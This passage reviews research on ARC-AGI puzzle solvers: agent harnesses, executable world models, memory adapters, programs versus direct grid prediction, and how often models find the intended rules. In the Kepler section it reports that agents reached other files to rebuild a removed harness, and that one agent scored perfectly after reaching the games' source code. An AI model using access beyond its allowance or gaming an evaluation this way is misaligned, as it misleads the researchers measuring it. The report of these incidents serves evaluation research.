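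The Duke harness finished all three public games available at the time, in about as many actions as people take. The Foundation then tried it on games its designers had not seen. In a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but in another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without it. A searchable record evidently doesn't help a model that doesn't know what to look for, though two games are too few to show how often that happens.

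### Do agents need to write the rules as a program?

In some harnesses, the agent has to write a world model as well as code that searches the record of past moves. The world model is a program that takes a frame and an action and predicts the next frame. The agent can then test plans in this program without using up moves in the real game.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one such harness, Schema. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% in the Foundation's own test. The 95.35% includes reruns. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

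Wu (2026), in *Kepler*, reports 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, for the equivalent of about $778. Wu's harness compares the world model with every recorded move. When the agent acts, the harness checks the model's prediction against the next frame and cancels the rest of the plan if they differ. But the score covers only a final, polished run through each game after the agent has learned it, while the official test also counts the learning. The final runs took about 7,300 actions across all 25 games, while the logs contain at least 13,688.

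Wu also tried removing the harness to measure its contribution. The attempt failed because the agents could access other files on the computer and rebuilt the harness. In another run, an agent got a perfect score after gaining access to the games' source code.

A better-controlled comparison comes from Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. Rodionov built four versions of one agent on OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool. All four can write and run Python whenever they like. They differ in what the prompts require:

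| Version | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Textual | Keep a written description of how the game works |
| Executable | Also maintain a program that simulates the game |
| Simplification | Also replace special cases in the program with shared rules when prompted |
| Verification | Also make the program reproduce every recorded frame exactly, using templates and checking tools |

The simplification step rests on the same idea as CompressARC, that a shorter explanation is more likely to hold in new situations. Exact replay resembles testing whether a program gets every demonstration right, and it has the same weakness. A world model can reproduce every past move and still be wrong about a move the agent has never tried.

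Rodionov ran each version with two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort, once on each of the 25 public games. The verification version came first in all four settings, sometimes only narrowly, but used far more resources. Simplification helped in three settings and hurt in the weakest one. Requiring a program did not reliably help by itself. With GPT-5.5, the textual version beat the executable one at both levels of effort. Maintaining a simulator takes work, and an agent that plans with a faulty one may make bad plans.

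Using a better model or more reasoning often helped more than any of these requirements. When Rodionov moved to GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, even the textual version finished every public level, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The verification version scored about 99% and could do so at lower effort.

The advantage of verification fits the explanation that solvers succeed by searching and checking what they find. Verification helps most when a model often gets the rules wrong, and a stronger model can partly do without it. However, the study can't separate the effect of verification from that of the templates and tools that came with it, and it tested no version with verification but without simplification. GPT-5.6 Sol was also released after the public games, so its developers may have trained it on them.

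Other evidence suggests that strong models describe games as rules anyway. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that the model wrote compact logical rules for each game and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state. According to Rodionov, the Foundation reviewed 160 replays by two weaker models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found cases where a model saw what an action did but never turned it into a correct general rule, or finished an early level without learning anything it could use on the next.

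### Perception or planning

Banwait argues that these failures begin earlier, when the model perceives the frame. A language model that receives a frame as 4,096 numbers has to reconstruct walls, shapes and distances from a line of text. Sarbloh therefore includes ordinary code, with no trained weights, that finds the objects in each frame, tracks them and describes how they relate.

To support the argument, Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in four forms:

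| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| The grid as numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12 to 24 |
| A picture and a description of the layout | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run Python | 6 |

People need about 10. The large difference between giving the model numbers and giving it a picture comes from a single trial on one tutorial level. In a second test, on a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone but finished in six actions after a briefing on what each object was for and how the game worked. A solver is supposed to discover these things itself. The result shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but not whether it had first failed to see the board or failed to infer the rules from it.

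Banwait's main term, "perceptual misinduction", is ambiguous in the same way, because it covers wrong beliefs about what an object does as well as what it is. Banwait blames this kind of error for 72% of the score Sarbloh lost on games where it got stuck.

Banwait used an answer key to grade several ways Sarbloh could describe a frame. A plain listing of the cells and objects scored 3 points out of 28, while a short briefing with computed relations and guesses about each object's role scored 25 and used 89% fewer tokens. On 23 games that Banwait had not used in development, the geometry was always right, but the guesses about roles were right only 6% to 50% of the time. Code can measure where the walls are, but it can't tell from one frame which object the player controls or what the goal is, so Sarbloh labels these as guesses and suggests a single action to test each one.

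In full play the briefing made much less difference. Sarbloh scored 59.4% on the public games without it and 63.5% with it, in one run each. Most of the solver's success on those games must therefore come from its other parts, such as the model and the ability to act through code. Even with the briefing, it scored only 16.53% on the hidden games. Those games are harder, and if all 55 private games share the nine hours, each gets about half as much time as a public game did.

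The Foundation takes the opposite view. It cites the 97.1% on TR87 as proof that a model can solve such games with frames in the standard text format, and concludes that perception can't be what limits scores. The result does show that perception isn't an absolute barrier, but the Duke harness let the model examine frames with Python, which may have made up for poor reading. Wu found a case where the missing information was visual. Over nineteen text-only sessions, the agent failed the last level of the game sp80. It succeeded after the harness began saving pictures of the animation between turns, which showed how objects deflected. The agent had also built up notes by then, so the pictures may not fully explain its success.

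### One model, two scores

In July 2026, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzle games. Its experiment left the pictures and the planning tools unchanged. The Foundation's test gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its visible reply. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model could see what it had recently done but not why, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

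OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. With these changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated only a sixth as many tokens. Both versions received frames as text, so better memory alone nearly tripled the score. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that perception determines performance.

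The Decoder compared OpenAI's new score of 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two probably come from different sets of games. Opus 5 had quadrupled the previous record, which would have been GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games. Opus 5's score was therefore probably on the semi-private games too, and OpenAI's was most likely on easier ones.

At launch, the Foundation said it chose a bare setup to see how a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for, like a person walking into the testing centre for the first time. A harness built for ARC-AGI-3 contains its designers' insight into the games, and the failure on BP35 suggested that such insight doesn't transfer. A single setup also lets people compare models from different companies.

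These are good reasons to exclude Schema or the Duke harness from the official ranking. They apply less well to retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI did not design for these games and uses in ChatGPT and Codex for every kind of work. Human testers could also remember what they had just been thinking. The stronger objection to allowing these features is that comparisons between companies may be unfair, since each company stores a model's reasoning in its own way and outsiders can't inspect it. Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" but considered different settings acceptable if companies report them clearly, along with the cost.

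The Foundation now publishes both kinds of score. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games in September (costs to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
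|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

More effort makes almost no difference to the score with the adapter, but without it the score rises by 24 points between medium and maximum effort. Harder thinking on each turn seems to partly compensate for the thoughts the model has lost. Using the adapter is also cheaper at every effort setting, because the model doesn't have to rediscover the same rules.

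The gap remained in the December results. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%. Astra leads Argon by about 20 points on the standard setup but by only 2.5 with adapters, so most of the difference between the two may be in how well they take notes for themselves.

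A standard score measures how well a model learns a game when it must write down everything it will need later, under the same conditions for every company. An adapter score measures the model together with the memory system its maker supplies, which is closer to what a customer uses. The public scores of Schema and Kepler also reflect the work of people who developed their harnesses on those same games.

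Tufa Labs' score of 72.56% also partly reflects its designers' work, but the lab earned it on private games that nobody on the team had seen. It is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, although the lab's offline solver could use its own tools and any form of memory, while a model on the standard setup has only the notes it carries forward. The adapter score is a fairer comparison in that respect, and the solver is 27 points below it.

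## Writing the rule or drawing the answer: controlled comparisons

Direct prediction beat program writing in the 2025 contest, but the teams also used different models and training data, so their scores don't show which method works better. A fairer test changes only what the solver has to produce. The Cornell team behind BARC did this by training one model on the same puzzles in two ways, to write programs and to predict grids. A November 2026 study asked a single commercial model for both.

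### The same puzzles, two kinds of output

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, on the invented puzzles in BARC. Each puzzle comes with the program that produced its outputs. The team trained one copy to write this program after reading the demonstrations, and the other to write the test output directly.

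For the main comparison, each copy trained on 100,000 puzzles generated from 100 real training tasks. On a new task, the program writer produces 2,048 programs, discards those that fail on a demonstration and chooses among the rest. The grid predictor uses beam search to find its most probable outputs. Both get two tries at each of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model that described the training puzzles | Program writer | Grid predictor | Both combined |
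|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
| GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the puzzles' code in both cases, so only the descriptions improved. That changed which method came out ahead, because the program writer gained almost 8 points and the grid predictor less than 2. The result of comparing the two methods can therefore depend on the training data, even when both receive the same data.

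The two models mostly solved different tasks. In the first row of the table, the program writer solved about 44 tasks and the grid predictor solved 54, which would total 98 with no overlap. Together they solved 78, so they had at most 20 in common.

Any two networks disagree to some extent because of randomness in training. To rule this out as the explanation, Li and colleagues trained many models of each kind with different random seeds. Models that wrote programs tended to solve the same tasks as each other, as did models that predicted grids, but there was no such match between the two kinds.

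On ConceptARC, which groups puzzles by the idea they use, the model that writes programs did better at counting, while the model that predicts the grid did better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical, or nearer the top or the bottom. Counting cells takes one line of Python, but it is hard to define exactly what makes a ragged shape "more horizontal". Cole and Osman similarly argue that program search does badly on perceptual problems because there are almost limitless ways to describe what is in a grid.

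Li and colleagues also found that programs are better at combining several concepts. This advantage doesn't show up on ConceptARC because each of its puzzles uses only one concept. Barbadillo later found that BARC's program writer solved just one of the 120 evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, even though that benchmark's combined rules should suit program writers. The advantage evidently wasn't enough for puzzles this hard.

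The puzzles that were hard for the two models were not the same ones that are hard for people. Li and colleagues sorted the evaluation tasks into five groups by how many people had solved them. The models did better than people on the hardest fifth and worse on the easiest fifth. How hard a rule is for people to see doesn't always match how hard it is to write in Python. The grid predictor showed the same pattern, perhaps because Python programs had generated nearly all its practice puzzles.

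### The gain from combining them

The combined solver tries the program writer first. If any program reproduces all the demonstrations, the solver submits that program's output. Otherwise, it uses the grid predictor.

Li and colleagues then scaled up both methods, using as many as 400,000 puzzles, 20,000 programs per task and test-time training for the grid predictor. The program writer reached 38.00%, the grid predictor 39.25% and the combination 54.375%. The average person scores 60.2% on the same tasks. These larger runs are a less controlled comparison, because only the grid predictor had test-time training and 100,000 extra examples from Re-ARC.

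The gain of 15 points is large, but these scores allow more overlap between the two models than the earlier scores did. Both models could have solved up to 91 of the same tasks, or about 60% of the tasks that at least one of them solved. The models may have become more alike as they improved.

In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the best entries using only one method scored around 40%, so only entries that combined methods could compete for the top. The ARChitects' winning entry doesn't fit this account, because it used direct prediction alone.

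Li and colleagues point out that a transformer can approximate any function, so in theory a grid predictor with unlimited training should learn to imitate whatever program the other model would write. The differences they measured therefore apply to models of a particular size and amount of training, and a much stronger model might show a different pattern.

### One reasoning model, with and without programs

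Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, tested such a model on the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. They used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a reasoning model, without any further training, and compared three setups:

- For direct answers, the model predicts the output grid 12 times for each test input, and the two most common grids become its guesses.
- For sampled programs, the model writes up to 16 programs per task. The software runs them on the demonstrations and submits the output of the program with the best score, followed by the best-scoring one that gives a different answer.
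- For evolved programs, the model writes one or two programs, and an evolutionary search edits and recombines them to get more demonstrations right. With a larger budget, the search occasionally asks the model for an edit.

The programs use a domain-specific language of 91 functions. The team developed it from the 1,000 public training tasks without looking at the evaluation tasks.

Direct answers solved 93 tasks, while the better program setup, the evolved one, solved 68. The programs still reached some tasks that direct answers did not:

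| | Solved by sampled or evolved programs | Not solved by either |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by direct answers | 65 | 28 |
| Not solved by direct answers | 7 | 20 |

A task counts as solved here only if all its test grids were right in at least two of three runs. Always choosing the better method for each task would solve 100 tasks, only 7 more than direct answers alone. Programs added much less for Gemini 3.5 Flash than they did in BARC, where the two methods were about equally strong and each solved many tasks the other missed.

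Some of the gap is due to the programming language. When the model could write ordinary Python instead, the number of tasks that at least one program setup solved rose from 72 to 81. That left 21 tasks that only direct answers solved and 9 that only programs solved.

"Direct" also means something different here than it did for BARC. BARC's grid predictor output the answer grid straight away, but Gemini 3.5 Flash first generates a long chain of reasoning, which may well include the rule in words. The experiment therefore measures what is lost when the model has to write its rule as working code, not whether it needed a rule at all.

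### How fair the comparison is

Predicting answers directly used the most model calls, an average of 16.7 per task, because it made 12 predictions for each test input and some tasks have several. Sampling programs used at most 16 calls per task, and evolving programs used about 8 because it often stopped early.

However, the budget can't explain much of the difference. With one prediction per test input, or 1.39 calls per task, direct answers scored 63.8 out of 120. (This score and those below give partial credit for tasks with several test inputs.) The evolved programs needed 5.16 calls per task to match that, and the sampled programs needed 9.9.

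A single program often fails, as Pourcel and colleagues had found on ARC-AGI-1, where Claude 4 Sonnet solved 20.75% of the evaluation tasks with one program each. Gemini 3.5 Flash managed about 35% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, so models have become much better at this, but they have improved even faster at drawing the answer. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash:

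| Samples | Direct answers | Programs in Python | Programs in the special language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| 2 | 104.1 | 61.3 | 55.4 |
| 4 | 107.7 | 69.5 | 60.0 |
| 8 | 110.2 | 73.0 | 67.0 |

This number of samples is drawn per test input for direct answers and per task for programs. With one sample, the newer model solved 31 more tasks than the older one when answering directly, but only about 10 more with Python and 5 more with the special language. The newer model used almost as many tokens per call for grids as for programs, so it wasn't simply thinking longer about the grids.

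The public evaluation tasks have been online since March 2025, so either model's training data may include them. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't exclude this. Memorised answers would probably help direct prediction most, since the model could output a memorised grid directly, but to write a program it would still have to find code that produces that grid and all the demonstration outputs. Some of the gap between the methods, and some of its growth between the two models, could therefore come from memorisation. Running both methods on the semi-private tasks would give a better estimate of the gap. The results also come from two models in one family, so they may not hold for models that other companies trained with more emphasis on code.

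### A program can fit and still be wrong

Consider a puzzle with a purple shape and a blue shape in each input. In the output, the blue shape has disappeared and the purple one has changed colour. Suppose that in the three demonstrations, purple shapes of 18, 25 and 34 cells turn green, red and orange. For a puzzle much like this, BARC's program writer produced the following rule, put here into plain words:

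```
count the purple cells
     1 to 10:   colour the shape yellow
    11 to 20:   colour the shape green
    21 to 30:   colour the shape red
more than 30:   colour the shape orange
erase the blue shape
```

The rule gets all three demonstrations right. It would turn a test shape with 23 cells red, but nothing in the puzzle suggests that size determines colour. The program erases the blue shape without using it, though a person would probably suspect that the blue shape determines the new colour. Li and colleagues list the real program among those that fit every demonstration but fail on the test.

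Such rules are easy to find because there are so few demonstrations. If three purple shapes also differ in width, or in distance from the edge, a program can sort them by that measurement instead and fit the demonstrations just as well. A solver needs some other reason to prefer the blue shape, such as expecting that the puzzle's designer put it there for a purpose.

In BARC's tests on ARC-AGI-1, only about 9% of the programs that fitted the demonstrations got the test wrong. In about half of the tasks where this happened, most of the fitting programs were still right, so a majority vote would have corrected the error.

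On ARC-AGI-2 the problem is much bigger. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found a program that reproduced every demonstration for 106 of the 120 tasks, more than the 93 solved by direct answers. But no program setup solved more than 68 tasks, so on at least 38 of the 106, such a program did not lead to a correct answer. The main difficulty was generalising to the test input, since the researchers rarely failed to find a program that fitted the demonstrations.

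In each run over the 120 tasks, at most two programs made the opposite error, getting the test right without reproducing the demonstrations. Discarding programs that fail the check therefore loses very few correct answers, but passing it is weak evidence that a program implements the intended rule.

### Missing rules and wrong choices

A solver can fail at this point because none of its programs has the right rule, or because it has one and submits another. The results for 16 sampled programs per task separate these failures:

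| Stage | Tasks, in three sets of samples |
|---|---|
| At least one program fits all the demonstrations | 102 to 106 |
| At least one of those also gets the test right | 71 to 72 |
| The solver submits a right answer | 61 to 64 |

On more than 30 tasks, the model wrote programs that fitted the examples but none that generalised to the test input. On about 9 others, it wrote a program that generalised, but the solver chose different ones. Better selection could therefore fix only about a quarter of these failures.

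The team tried to improve the selection with a classifier trained on the public training tasks to recognise good programs. Using it to rank independent samples from the model gained 4.4 tasks. It made no measurable difference for evolved programs, probably because these are slightly edited versions of one another and few features distinguish the right one.

Another approach uses direct prediction to choose among programs. In *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025), one language model writes many candidate programs, and a second, usually stronger one predicts the test output after seeing the programs' outputs. The solver then picks the candidate output that most resembles the prediction. The second model runs far less often than the first, so it can be more expensive. In *The Price of an Explanation*, direct answers were right much more often than programs, which makes them a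 promising basis for choosing. However, no method of choosing can help on a task where every program is wrong.

For 27 of the 28 tasks that only direct answers solved, at least one program run had found a program that fitted the demonstrations. The same model could draw the right grid for these tasks, but its programs, and those the search derived from them, followed a different rule. Perhaps the model had the right idea but lost part of it when writing code. A program must specify in advance how to handle every input, whereas someone drawing the answer can deal with anything unusual in the test grid when they reach it.

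The 28 tasks give this some support. They have larger grids than the tasks that both methods solved, and 54% of them have more than one test input, compared with 26%. A single program has to work on all of a task's test inputs, while a model that answers directly can work out each output grid separately. But direct answering also gets 12 more predictions for each extra input, which could explain part of its lead on these tasks.

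Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest having the model answer first and then write a program that explains its answer, though they did not test this. Nguyen and Trinh's Qwen3.8 solver works similarly, and its programs improved the score.

BARC's way of combining the methods would have solved fewer tasks here than direct answers alone. It uses a program whenever one fits, so it would have used programs for 106 tasks and direct answers for the other 14. It could have solved at most 82 tasks (68 with programs and 14 with direct answers), compared with 93 for direct answers alone. Putting programs first made sense for BARC because nine in ten of the programs that fitted were right.

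### What the check is good for

A solver can use even an unreliable check to decide when to stop. A sampler that stops once it has two programs that reproduce every demonstration but give different test outputs used 38% fewer calls than one that always writes 16 programs, and both scored 66.3. The evolved setup used 49% fewer calls and scored 66.9. A solver that predicts answers directly could stop when several predictions agree, but agreement doesn't test them against the demonstrations.

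Stopping at the first program that fits would cut the number of calls by 73% but lower the score from 66.3 to 56.0. That first program is often something like the cell-counting rule. Waiting for a second program that gives a different answer lets the solver use its two guesses on two different interpretations of the puzzle.

The check also makes it possible to improve programs without calling the model again. Evolutionary search raised the average score from 41.8 to 51.7 when it started from one program per task, and from 49.2 to 58.4 when it started from two. This helps about as much as doubling the number of programs the model writes. Half the searches took seven seconds or less, though the average was 100 seconds.

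The search changes and recombines the pieces of a program, such as a function or one of its settings. It improved results more in the special language, where every piece is a meaningful grid operation, than in ordinary Python, where the gain from two starting programs was 6.1 tasks. Python programs were better before the search, so the two languages performed almost equally well after it.

More searching did not close the gap between fitting the demonstrations and generalising. When the team quadrupled the limits on 188 searches that had reached them, no result changed. Asking the model for edits during the search gained about four tasks over using the same number of calls for new programs, which is within the variation between runs. Once a program gets every demonstration right, checking it against them reveals no more errors and provides no way to distinguish the intended rule from one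 that fits by coincidence.

### Searching without a model

When Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues removed the language model and evolved programs in the same programming language without it, the search solved none of the 120 tasks. In three runs, it never found a program that reproduced all of a task's demonstrations.

AlexNot, the symbolic solver by Case and Danger, also runs an evolutionary search without a language model, yet it solved 16 of the same 120 tasks. It needed about 30 seconds of processor time per task, while the searches in *The Price of an Explanation* could run for up to 15 minutes, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the difference.

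AlexNot uses hand-written pattern-matchers to steer its search towards likely programs. In the two-by-two puzzle, a pattern-matcher could detect that each output has a single colour and that this colour appears exactly once in the input. Without a language model, the other search has 91 functions to choose from and no guidance on which ones suit the puzzle.

They also score programs differently. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues count the share of demonstration outputs that a program gets exactly right. With three demonstrations there are only four possible scores, and almost every random program gets zero, so the search has nothing to select for. AlexNot looks for the program that gives the most compact description of the grids. A program that accounts for part of a grid can shorten the description, so partial progress can improve its score.

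Case and Danger could also read the public evaluation tasks while designing AlexNot, whereas the 91 functions came from the training tasks alone. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most. Adding AlexNot's pattern-matchers and then its scoring method to the other search would show how much each contributes.

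## Whether solvers find the intended rules: prior exposure, shortcuts and errors

Many of Gemini 3.5 Flash's programs fitted every demonstration but got the test grid wrong, which showed that their rules were faulty. A faulty rule that gets the test grid right is much harder to detect. For example, the digit-sum rule solves the two-by-two puzzle and would earn full marks in the contest. A solver may also produce the right grid because it has trained on many similar puzzles. To tell these cases apart, researchers have disguised familiar puzzles, asked models to state their rules, and tested the same rule on many more inputs.

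### What a private set protects against

In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues argue that the reasoning of current AI models depends on what the models already know. They think AI can reliably automate a type of task if the training data covers it well enough and there is some way to check the answers. Their examples are mathematics olympiads, programming contests and ARC-AGI-2. They write that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way.

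A private set stops a solver from memorising the answers, but a team can still train on the same kind of puzzle. Even if the two-by-two puzzle and its answer, a block of four 8s, were private, a model that had practised on thousands of puzzles in which a single coloured cell fills, frames or crosses its grid would have little left to work out. Matching the public and hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty makes public scores more informative, but it also makes the public tasks better practice for the hidden ones.

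ARC Prize calls this overfitting on knowledge. The model succeeds on new tasks because they closely resemble its training data, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorises its examples and fails on new ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would do on less familiar tasks. ARC Prize also sees this as a sign of progress, because a model must be able to adapt what it knows before it can overfit in this way.

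The ARC Prize Foundation's main evidence is that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour names unprompted, which is a good sign that the model had seen ARC data. But knowing that 3 means green doesn't help solve a puzzle, and the Foundation could not tell whether the exposure was deliberate.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, measured part of the effect. They replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark, and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version of the public evaluation tasks:

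| Puzzles | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The rules are the same in both versions, yet the model lost about a sixth of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and a third on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to ARC's digits. The drop could also have occurred because grids of digits are common in other text, or because a language model may read several punctuation marks as one token, which would hide the boundaries between cells. The test also doesn't detect the kind of exposure that worries the Foundation most, because a model that has learned ARC's typical rules can still use them when the digits change.

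Testing solvers on new puzzles can help show whether prior exposure raises their scores. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles about the 16 concepts in ConceptARC, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and checked them by hand. Eight open-weight reasoning models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new puzzles. Some of the difference may come from exposure to the originals, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, the solver must draw its count as coloured stripes on top of the input grid. Human scores on both sets would help separate the two causes.

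### Grading the rule separately from the answer

In their main experiment, Beger and colleagues asked models to state the rule as well as produce the output grid. They used ConceptARC because its puzzles are simple and each has a clear intended idea. Its 160 puzzles have three test inputs each, which gave 480 cases. The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The team compared the models' rules with rules that people had written in an earlier study of the same puzzles.

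The researchers sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fit the demonstrations, and rules that don't fit them. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed 85% of the time.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude instead found the colour codes that occurred least often, sorted them numerically and returned the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the right test answer, but it treats colour codes as quantities, as the digit-sum rule does. In another puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number and removed the first two. That rule also fitted the demonstrations but failed the test.

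The table shows results for models that received the puzzles as text and could run Python:

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

o3's grids were correct slightly more often than people's, but more than a quarter of its correct grids came with the wrong rule. The comparable share for people is uncertain, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended, the human share would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real difference could be well under 20 points. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models read digits, which make arithmetic rules easier to come up with. Beger and colleagues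 acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they were given digits.

A model may not have found its answer using the rule it stated. The answer grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the team examined, but the rule often changed between attempts. When each model tried 48 cases three times, its rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of them.

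Grid accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When the puzzles were given as images, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases but produced the correct grid in only 29.2%. Gemini did so in 23.5% and 5.8% of cases, respectively. The models often found the rule but got the grid size wrong or misplaced cells.

All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose better rules. Researchers can't use this method on the 2024 and 2025 contest winners, because those solvers output only grids. Solvers built on reasoning models do output their reasoning. Nguyen and Trinh had a language model check 1,144 of their model's successful attempts, and it found only one that asserted an unjustified rule. However, it was checking for faulty reasoning, not whether each rule matched the one the puzzle's designer intended.

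### Using the same rule again

A solver that has the right rule should be able to apply it to any suitable input. ARC can't test this well, since most tasks have only one or two test inputs. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their new puzzles ten test inputs. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the inputs. It got at least one right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

Taken alone, the 93% could overstate the model's ability to find rules, but the 23% probably understates it. A model that has the right rule but a 10% chance of a copying error on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time. If the model being tested had an independent 63% chance of solving each input, it would complete just 1% of the puzzles. It must therefore have found a reliable rule for many of them and a partly correct one for others, though the scores don't show how many fall into each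 group.

The team also trained two small networks from scratch on the three demonstrations of each puzzle. The Tiny Recursive Model got all ten inputs right in 0.1% of the puzzles, and VARC, the image-based solver, did so in 2%. Both ran without the altered copies and test-time training that normally raise their scores. With 24 demonstrations per puzzle instead of three, VARC completed 58%, more than any of the reasoning models. It could learn most of the rules but needed far more examples than ARC provides.

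*PotARCin* tests five uses of a rule. After seeing the demonstrations, a model must write the rule as a program, judge whether five new pairs follow it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, five commercial and open models produced the correct grid for 63% to 89% of tasks, but passed all five tests for only 21% to 58%. On 50 new tasks, they passed all five for 1% to 8%.

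Passing five tests is harder than passing one, even for a solver that understands the rule. A model with a 90% chance on each test would pass all five only 59% of the time if the chances were independent. The models' ranking is more informative, because it changes with the measure used. MiniMax M2.5 drew more correct grids than Kimi K2.5 (73% to 63%) but passed all five tests about half as often (21% to 39%), so the models evidently differ in some way that grid accuracy doesn't measure.

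The study also found that models often wrote a correct program and then gave another answer that contradicted it. But each test was in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again and may have reached a different one. Simple inconsistency seems to explain much of the problem, because on 20 tasks that GPT-5.4 had passed, repeating one test five times exposed a failure 20.2% of the time, compared with 25.5% for five different tests. The researchers did not measure how often people pass all five, so the scores can't be used to judge how far the models fall short of human understanding.

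### How people and machines go wrong

People also settle on rules the designer did not intend. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied this through wrong answers in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They took a record of people's attempts at the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and removed answers that seemed to be slips, which left 6,261 different wrong grids from 1,387 people.

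For each wrong grid, the team looked for a program that would produce it:

1. They start with a program that solves the task correctly.
2. A language model sees the task, the program and the wrong grid, and suggests changes to a few lines.
3. The software runs each changed program on the test input.
4. It keeps the program only if the output matches the wrong grid in every cell.

This worked for about half of the wrong attempts, with an average of just under three changed lines. Many human errors are therefore close to the right rule. In one task, every shape turns blue except the odd one out, which turns red. The most common mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two demonstrations but not the third.

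About 21% of the human errors that the team could reproduce came from such partial rules, which fitted some but not all of the demonstrations, and under 2% came from programs that fitted all of them. On the training tasks, partial rules were more than twice as likely to fit the first demonstrations shown as the last ones, which suggests that some people settled on a rule before checking every example. The programs that reproduced errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. When the team used the same method to produce correct grids, the programs became only 5% shorter, so most of the simplification came from the errors themselves.

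The most common type of error was to use the wrong feature, such as an object's position instead of its rarity. The team then ran the same analysis on two open-weight reasoning models:

| Solver | Correct answers | Extra shortening of error programs | Errors from using the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23% | 49% |
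| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 19% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% | 64% |
| People | 60% | 14% | 45% |

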